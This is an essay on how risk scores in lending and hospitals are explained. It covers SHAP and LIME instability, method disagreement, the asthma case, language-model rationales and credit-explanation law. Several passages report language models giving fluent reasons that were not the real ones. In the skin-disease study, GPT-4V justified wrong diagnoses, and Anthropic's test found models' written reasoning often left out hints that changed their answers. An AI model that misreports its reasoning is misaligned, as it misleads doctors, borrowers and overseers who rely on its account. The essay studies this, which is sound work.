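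A modern readable model probably loses little accuracy on many lending and hospital data sets. The larger gap in AUC between the National Early Warning Score and eCARTv5 is a poor guide to this loss because eCARTv5 also uses far more information about each patient. A hospital or lender can measure the loss by fitting an explainable boosting machine and a boosted-tree model to the same records and inputs, then comparing both on later cases.

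## When computed reasons mislead

An explanation can mislead in three ways. It can misdescribe the model, for example by listing a loan applicant's card use as the main reason for a score when the model hardly used it. It can describe the model accurately, which researchers call faithfulness, while the model is wrong about the world. Or readers can misinterpret a correct explanation, usually by taking the reasons it lists as causes of the outcome or as advice on how to change it. Better explanation software can fix only the first problem.

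### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose the lender's file records card use twice, once from its own accounts and once from a credit bureau, and the two figures always agree. The model raises the risk from 10% to 34% if either figure is high. Whichever figure the software reveals first gets all 24 points, and the other gets none. The Shapley method averages over both orders, so each figure gets 12 points. An unrelated input worth 15 points would then top the list, although card use accounts for 24. Replacing one input at a time does even worse here, because the other figure is still high and the prediction doesn't change, so both figures get zero.

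Suppose a second model uses only the lender's figure and a third uses only the bureau's, and all three models give the same risk for any given applicant. If the software fills gaps with the reference applicant's values, the second model's explanation attributes 24 points to the lender's figure and the third model's attributes them to the bureau's. Each explanation is faithful to its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports the same problem with trained models, which can match in their predictions and still get different SHAP reasons.

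The software could instead fill gaps by averaging over borrowers who share the known values. The bureau's figure would then get 12 points even in the model that doesn't use it, because the lender's figure can be worked out from it. This is more serious when the unused input is sensitive. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that an explanation can make a model seem to depend on race when it depends on something correlated with race, such as age.

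When lenders retrain a model, they can change which of several overlapping inputs it relies on most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 boosted-tree models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the leading reason depended on which model the software explained. But the researchers found no such changes in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, because one input in each correlated pair clearly mattered more than the other. In their own simulation of income and debt-to-income ratio, the order of the two inputs changed only 8% of the time, although their introduction likens the choice between them to a coin flip.

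The strongest reasons may be fairly safe to rely on. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares 100 models of credit card default. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, while one measure of repayment status took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. These rankings summarise all borrowers, so they don't show how stable any one borrower's reasons were.

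Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 models. This gave every refused applicant in their simulation a stable leading reason, with income measures tied in 12.3% of cases. However, a lender that decides with one model would then be explaining 24 others as well. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends attributing the score to groups of inputs, which avoids that problem. If the software treats the two card-use figures as one input, they get 24 points in all three models above. Someone still has to decide which inputs belong together, which is easy for duplicates and harder for income and debt.

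### Different reasons from the same model

The reasons can also change when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant from German Credit, a public data set of about 1,000 borrowers. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. The model's confidence in the refusal was high both times. The reasons differed because the software filled in unknown inputs from a small sample of other borrowers' records, and each run drew a new sample.

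Later methods have only partly fixed this instability. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100 records, the size common in SHAP's own tutorials, and cite earlier work that found steadier results with 1,000. Larger samples take longer to process, and even with 100 records, one run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. A newer technique for choosing representative records could make the sizes of the contributions more consistent between runs, but their order remained about as unstable as with random sampling. Replacing the records with a few cluster averages made the results more consistent, but they were sometimes far from those obtained with the full training data.

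For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm described earlier removes the sampling variation. Someone must still choose the reference population, and that choice can also change the leading reason.

LIME's explanations vary from run to run because it draws its altered copies at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats as established both this variation and the finding that grouping ages into bands can change how important SHAP makes age look. Studies differ on which method is more stable. SHAP was steadier than LIME on the synthetic data in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), but LIME was the most stable of six methods on German Credit in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025). A developer can make either method repeatable by fixing the random seed. The officer then sees the same chart every time,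 but that chart may still come from an unrepresentative random sample.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy making refusal more likely and another showed it making refusal less likely.

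The researchers developed measures of agreement from what they heard. Feature agreement is the share of the top reasons that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared reason only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method lists card use, applications and income, and another lists applications, card use and credit history, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is zero.

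They then compared six methods on German Credit and on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs to COMPAS's seven. In a separate survey, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The researchers judged that 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the practitioner didn't know what to do.

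Disagreement alone doesn't prove either method is unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods measure different quantities. The two SHAP runs on the German applicant are a clearer failure because both estimated the same quantity, so at least one estimate must have been poor.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries another remedy, training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. A loan officer is then less likely to face two conflicting charts. But two methods can agree and both mislead, so agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

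### A mathematical limit

Even an exact attribution may not tell an applicant how to lower her risk score. Suppose she uses 90% of her card limit, and the attribution compares this with a reference of 30%. In one model, predicted risk rises in a straight line from 10% at the reference to 34% at her level. In another, it rises from 10% at the reference to 40% at 70% use, then falls to 34% at 90%. The attribution to card use is 24 points in both models. But if she pays her card down to 80%, her predicted risk falls to 30% in the first model and rises to 37% in the second.

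Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear. Linear here means that if the inputs don't interact, each gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the score near a particular case. If the models under consideration can take sufficiently varied shapes, then in the worst case

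specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Even a coin flip reaches this limit, with 50% for each. The proof works like the card example. For any attribution, there are models that share it but behave in opposite ways near the case.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tabular data. The tests did not cover boosted trees, which are common in lending and hospital scores, so they don't show how often a TreeSHAP chart would mislead. The theorem does not apply to scorecards built on linear models.

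The theorem is narrower than some later papers claim. Caraker and colleagues wrongly cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist; SHAP has both. A simple way to avoid the problem is to query the model directly. To find out how paying down the card would change the score, a lender can run the model at 85%, 80% and 70%. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind once someone has defined the question.

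In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can also make explanations mislead on purpose, by building a model that decides by race or gender while both methods report harmless reasons. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor who suspects discrimination should also compare the model's decisions across groups, because that check doesn't depend on the explanations.

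### The asthma case

The best-known example of a faithful explanation of a dangerous model comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one of these rules lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for these patients, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

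A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers judged it too risky to use because they couldn't see what else it had learned. Rich Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2015 using a readable generalised additive model. It isolated the same asthma effect in a separate term, which developers could correct by hand. Deleting asthma from the records before training would be less safe, because a model might learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

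Accuracy tests would not have caught the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 11% of other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a risk of 8% is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. But if the hospital sends them home because of that score, their risk rises to 20%.

The explanation helped the developers because they saw the asthma effect across all patients, had time to ask doctors about it, and could change the model. A ward doctor would see a low score for one patient and, beneath it, "asthma: lowers risk". A doctor who found this absurd might discount the score, which would help. Another might conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia or that this patient needs less care. The explanation supports neither conclusion, because it shows only that earlier patients with asthma, given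 the care they then received, died less often.

Even an explanation that is fully faithful to the model can be misread as describing causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that attributions describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that the data satisfy even more rarely.

A correct model can lead to the same mistake. Suppose an oxygen sensor reads low in cold rooms, and the model uses room temperature to correct for it. The explanation will rightly list temperature, but a doctor may take this to mean that the cold is harming the patient. Afroogh and colleagues describe such inputs, called suppressor variables, as a common source of confusing explanations.

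A loan applicant can go wrong by treating a counterfactual explanation as advice. If the explanation is that lower card use would reduce her risk score, she might pay off her card with a loan from a relative. Her card use and score would fall, but she would owe as much as before. The explanation was correct about how to change the model's output, but it didn't cover how to become less likely to default.

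### Is explanation necessary?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that explanations cannot establish whether a single prediction is right. An explanation is an approximation that may be wrong, and the doctor usually has no way to tell. Even a good explanation needs interpretation. A heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray led the model to predict pneumonia but not what in that part mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The researchers therefore recommended thorough testing on many patients as the basis for trust, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

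For risk scores, I would claim only that an explanation gives better grounds for rejecting a score than for accepting one.

In the earlier example of the mistyped breathing rate, naming the input leads a colleague to the error. But a score can be wrong for reasons that no input reveals, and its explanation will look as sensible as that of a correct score. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where cases in a review band often lie.

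The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed effective drugs for decades without knowing how they worked, and trials justified the practice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. One reply to London is that the results of drug trials carry over to new hospitals better than the results of model tests do. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into the decision, and can withhold it if the patient differs from the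 people in the trials.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same comparison with an unexplained model if its developers publish who was in the training data. This is a good answer for age or ethnicity, but it wouldn't have helped with asthma, because the training data included plenty of asthma patients and the problem was how hospitals had treated them. The strongest practical argument for explanation is that it helps people find faults of that kind, though this requires only that developers and auditors can inspect the model.

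Other critics of London set a higher standard. According to Mattioli and Pelillo's *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), Christian Herzog holds that trust also needs justification and accountability, and Florian Boge and Axel Mosig hold that medical explanations should offer causal hypotheses that researchers can test. An ordinary SHAP chart offers no such hypothesis, so most current explanations also fall short of Boge and Mosig's standard.

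Explanations can also help the person the decision affects. If the lender cites four recent applications as a reason and the applicant made only two, she can dispute the record. This helps her even if loan officers don't become more accurate, but the explanation has to be faithful to the model, or she will check the wrong entry.

Some people hold that an explanation is owed even if it does not improve accuracy, so an experiment that found no gain in accuracy would not refute them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed explicability as a fifth principle of AI ethics, alongside the four long established in medicine: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. This position still sets a demanding test for the software. If a lender gives an applicant three reasons, and a second run would have produced three others, it has not told her why it refused the loan.

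## Reasons written by language models

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can turn a SHAP chart into a sentence: "Her risk is high mainly because she uses 90% of her card limit and has applied for credit four times in the past year." The sentence is easy to read, but a loan officer can't tell from it whether the reasons came from the scoring model or from general knowledge about why borrowers default.

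The reasons a language model writes for a risk score depend on the information it has. In the simplest design, it rewrites SHAP values as prose. It can also find passages in a lending policy or clinical guideline to show beside another model's score, or judge the risk itself and write the rationale.

### Where unsupported statements enter

Rewriting is the easiest design to check, because someone can compare each sentence with the numbers. But the language model may misread card use's contribution of 0.90 in log odds as "a 90% higher risk", when card use added 14 percentage points. It may reverse the direction of a factor's effect, so that a clean payment record appears to count against the applicant. It may also add a cause, such as "her heavy card use suggests that she is struggling to pay her bills." The SHAP values contain nothing about her bills, and she has never paid late. This last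 error is the hardest to spot, because the same claim would be true of many other borrowers.

The language model's prose also repeats any error in the attribution. If a second SHAP run gave different reasons, the language model would describe those just as smoothly.

Retrieval software typically converts the question and each passage of the policy into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that does this for lenders. Its best search method put the right passage first for 26 of 28 test questions, but those questions covered nine sections of a lending policy, and a bank's full rulebook would be harder to search.

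A loan officer who sees a correct policy passage next to a risk score may mistake it for a reason for the score. Suppose the policy requires a second signature for any applicant who uses more than 80% of her card limit. The rule applies to this applicant, but it doesn't explain why the model put her risk at 34%, because the model never used the policy. CredWise keeps the probability, the SHAP values and the policy text as separate items, which should make this mistake less likely. Tiwari checked the combined output on one applicant to confirm that each part was present and valid, but that check doesn't show whether a loan officer would distinguish between the parts.

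Some medical systems break an answer into individual claims, look up guideline text for each one, and correct the claims that the text doesn't support. This works well for treatment advice, where a guideline may state which drug to give. It is less useful for explaining a risk score. A guideline can show that fast breathing is a warning sign, but not that fast breathing moved this patient's score from 60 to 95. A rationale could therefore pass the check on every claim and still misdescribe the model.

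When the language model also makes the risk judgment, readers have no separate score or attribution to compare with its explanation. The model can misread the record, estimate the risk badly, or give reasons that played no part in the estimate. An estimate such as "about 30%" may not be calibrated, and a hospital would have to follow many patients to find out. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, the language model helped people question another model's prediction.

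### A test on loan decisions

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could repeat a credit model's reasons and whether they could work them out unaided. The researchers trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, each with 24 inputs, on 39,239 Lending Club loans issued between 2007 and 2011. For each borrower, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to the prediction, using SHAP for XGBoost and the coefficient multiplied by the borrower's value for the logistic regression. They then gave 500 borrowers' cases to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

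In the first test, the language models received the ranking and had to return it unchanged. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude changed delinquencies in the "past 2 years" to the "past 2 months". A loan officer would probably not have noticed. The result is strong evidence that these models can copy a list, but much weaker evidence that they can write a faithful paragraph. The instructions allowed only the names of the inputs, so the outputs contained no units, directions or causes and could not have included the errors described above.

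In the second test, the researchers gave the language models the borrower's details and the predicted chance of default, but no ranking of the inputs, and asked them to name the four inputs that had contributed most to the prediction. They repeated the test with two worked examples in the instructions, one from the borrower with the highest predicted risk and one from the borrower with the lowest. The table gives the average share of the four reasons that matched the reference ranking.

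| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17% on average. Without examples, the best result was only slightly better than chance, and three of the six results were well below it. Examples helped more with the logistic regression, which applies the same coefficients to everyone. With XGBoost, an input's weight can change from one borrower to the next, so two examples are less informative. Even in the best XGBoost result, fewer than half of the reasons were among the four inputs that SHAP ranked highest.

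The logistic regression figures call for some caution because multiplying each coefficient by the borrower's value compares the borrower with someone whose inputs are all zero. Unless the developers rescale the inputs first, that includes a credit score of zero. A language model's reasons could differ from such a ranking and still be sensible. SHAP is a better reference, though another explanation method might have ranked the inputs differently.

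All three language models are older than the current leading ones, and newer ones might guess the reasons better, but a borrower's file and predicted risk don't contain enough information to recover them. As in the earlier example of the duplicated card-use figure, two credit models can give the same applicant the same risk while relying on different inputs. A language model given only the applicant's file and predicted risk can't determine which credit model it is explaining. It would need the attribution, or permission to run the credit model on altered files. Geng and colleagues recommend using language models to present attributions that someone can audit. Their results support at least the view that language models shouldn't supply the reasons themselves.

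### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

A language model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece to fit the text before it. If it gives the answer first, it then writes a rationale to fit that answer. It has learned from many loan refusals and medical notes, so it can write a convincing rationale whether or not the answer is right.

In the skin-disease experiments reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as lopsided, a standard sign of melanoma. The researchers found that GPT-4V usually cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see and rarely invented one outright, which makes its explanations harder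 to dismiss.

Asking for the reasoning before the answer helps somewhat, because the model then produces its answer partly from the written steps. But those steps may leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

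A correct answer doesn't show that a language model relied on the text it was given. Windisch points out that a model classifying published cancer trials as successes or failures may recognise a trial's title or registration number from its training data, and could then classify the trial correctly without relying on the abstract. His test reverses the result in the abstract but keeps the identifying details, so a model that relies on the abstract should change its answer.

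A lender could do the same with its own software. If the rationale attributes the risk to card use of 90%, the lender can change that figure to 30%, adjust the balance or limit to match, and ask again. If the risk stays at 34%, the rationale is doubtful. This takes more work than reading the rationale, but it tests how the model uses the file.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful as a list of things to check. It could lead a nurse to the mistyped breathing rate in the earlier example even if that input had no effect on the score. Such a rationale is much less useful for finding faults in the model. The doctors could object to the asthma rule because they could read it. A language model that had learned the same pattern might have justified the low score with the patient's age and normal blood pressure instead.

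### Written explanations and skin disease

The main experiments on written explanations for clinicians concern diagnosis, mostly from images, which is a different task from reading a risk score. A diagnosis is right or wrong, and a doctor can check an explanation such as "irregular border" against the picture. With a 30% risk, the doctor can check the inputs but can't see the risk itself. Treatment advice differs from both because a guideline may contain the answer.

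Xu and colleagues compared four displays of an AI's diagnosis. One added only the AI's confidence, and the others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The researchers measured accuracy and people's confidence in their own answers. They describe some results as showing trust, but those results are changes in accuracy after people saw the AI's advice, which are closer to a measure of reliance.

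In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin marks were melanoma or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, of which the AI classified 10 correctly. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
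| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would beat the plain diagnosis whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer who looked only at the overall gain would choose them, but people who saw them followed the AI more without becoming more selective about when to follow it. Even explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor were persuasive.

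The second experiment asked 153 primary care doctors to do a harder task, naming the disease from a picture with up to three guesses. The published accounts of the results seem to disagree. The abstract of the 2025 preprint says experienced doctors benefited whether or not the AI was right. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news report on that version, says the doctors did best with the diagnosis alone and gained least from written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, emphasises that their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

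The sources agree more on the figures than on how to describe them. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 with the diagnosis alone, and that the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The preprint has the same figures. It also reports almost no change in the doctors' accuracy when the AI was wrong, so "benefiting" is too strong a word for those cases. The AI's diagnoses clearly helped the doctors, but the experiment did not show that written reasons made them more or less accurate than the diagnosis alone.

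Written explanations did improve how well doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for doctors who saw the explanations, compared with 0.08 without the AI. This closer match could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient, even if the first diagnosis is no better.

The evidence that doctors resist bad advice is weaker than it looks. Without the AI, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. The researchers also counted people as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would miss two such cases 78% of the time and be counted as deferential. A comparison with 320 medical students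 on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that experience offers some protection.

That protection may depend on the doctor thinking first. In half of the design, people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and in the other half they saw it from the start. Among doctors who read written explanations, seeing the diagnosis first raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any display. However, final accuracy was about the same in either order, and the measure of deference has the weakness just described.

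Another trial gives more reason not to assume that doctors are immune to bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes how 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other group suggestions with serious errors inserted. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

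### Explanation formats for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of a written explanation matters. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The researchers measured accuracy and how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis, a measure of reliance rather than trust.

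Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those given the list. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

Their other results give that conclusion less support. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. That one extra correct case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this also removed the cases where AI support made the most difference. A separate analysis of all 20 cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis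 and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

The most direct evidence on whether the reasoning exposed errors comes from cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Radiologists adopted the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a single diagnosis. Reading the reasoning made almost no difference, although the wrong cases were not all the same in the two groups.

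When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, radiologists adopted that choice 80% of the time. Doctors use such lists to keep other possibilities in mind, so one might have expected this format to make them more critical. When the first choice was wrong but the researchers judged the explanation correct, radiologists still adopted the wrong diagnosis 63% of the time.

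## What the law requires to be explained

American and European law require explanations of some risk scores. Credit law mostly serves the refused borrower, who needs the reasons so that she can correct an error or challenge the decision. The rules on clinical software mostly serve the doctor, who needs to know how far to rely on a score before acting on it. A customer whose payment is blocked by a fraud model has the weakest claim to an explanation.

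### Refused borrowers in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since 1976 it has also entitled people to reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

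The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and that it may not leave out a principal one. This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the age of an applicant's car was a main factor, the lender must list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

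The duty to give reasons also covers human judgment. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a review range, which the CFPB calls a gray band, and the officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. A lender therefore can't just copy the top factors from a SHAP chart into the notice when an officer made the final decision.

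Suppose the lender automatically refuses the applicant from the earlier examples because of her card use and her four recent applications. The table applies the rules to four possible notices.

| Reason given | Specific enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score" | No | Regulation B expressly rules this out |
| "Unsatisfactory credit record" | Probably not | It hides the actual factors, and she has never paid late |
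| "Late payments" | No | It is specific but false |
| "Share of card limit in use; number of credit applications in the past year" | Yes | It names the two factors that raised her predicted risk |

Even the last notice leaves out her estimated risk of 34%, the cutoff of 25% and how far her card use would have to fall.

The CFPB's commentary accepts two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to either. In the earlier scorecard example, comparing the applicant with the best possible values made her short credit history the leading reason. If people who just pass resemble the reference applicant in that example, neither approved method would list credit history at all. A lender that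 compares everyone with the best values could therefore have trouble defending its notices, although researchers at Wells Fargo found that lenders commonly use references close to those values.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender relies on a consumer report, which is information about the applicant from a credit bureau or similar company. The lender must identify that company, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. A borrower's rights can therefore depend on how the lender obtained her rent payment record. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It usually lists up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries into her file.

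These key factors explain the credit score, and they can differ from the reasons for refusal that ECOA requires. A short credit history might be the main factor lowering the applicant's bureau score, even though the lender, using its own model, refused her because of her card use and credit applications. Under the CFPB's commentary, a list of key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA.

### The withdrawn circulars

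The CFPB twice addressed complex models directly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders that use them must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The footnote covers many of the problems with SHAP and LIME described earlier.

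The second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the sample form that many lenders use for refusals. The form has 23 ready-made reasons and a space for others, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The CFPB told lenders not to tick the nearest reason if it wasn't the real one. If a model counted an applicant's profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough either, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission accused a lender, CompuCredit, of reducing limits for customers who used pawn shops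 and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some of the guidance. The CFPB claims in the notice that many of the documents misread the law or added burdens without proper procedure, but it raises no specific objection to either circular.

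Withdrawing the 2023 circular did not remove lenders' duty to explain, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circular states that such circulars impose no legal requirements on lenders, and the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. A lender that can't identify those factors has the same legal problem as before, but without the circular's worked examples and explicit warning about approximate explanations. It also faces less pressure from the CFPB, which announced in the withdrawal notice that it was cutting enforcement to what statutes require. Other federal regulators, state attorneys general and, under some of these laws, borrowers can still act.

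The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. But one affects what a borrower can do with the reasons in a notice, since the regulation no longer recognises claims that a neutral rule is unlawful because it harms one group more than another. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral factor now counts as discrimination only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. A notice might show that a model used rent records, but not why the lender chose them.

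States can add their own duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado has adopted AI rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending. The rules also specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the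 logic involved".

Lenders often buy scores from other companies, which left it unclear who had to explain them. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case was concerned that SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, because it hadn't made the decision, and that the lender couldn't give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had computed the score.

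The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

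An agency falls under Article 22 if lenders follow its score almost every time, but may not if their officers often depart from it. The legal question is how heavily lenders rely on the score, and they can rely heavily on a poor score as well as an excellent one.

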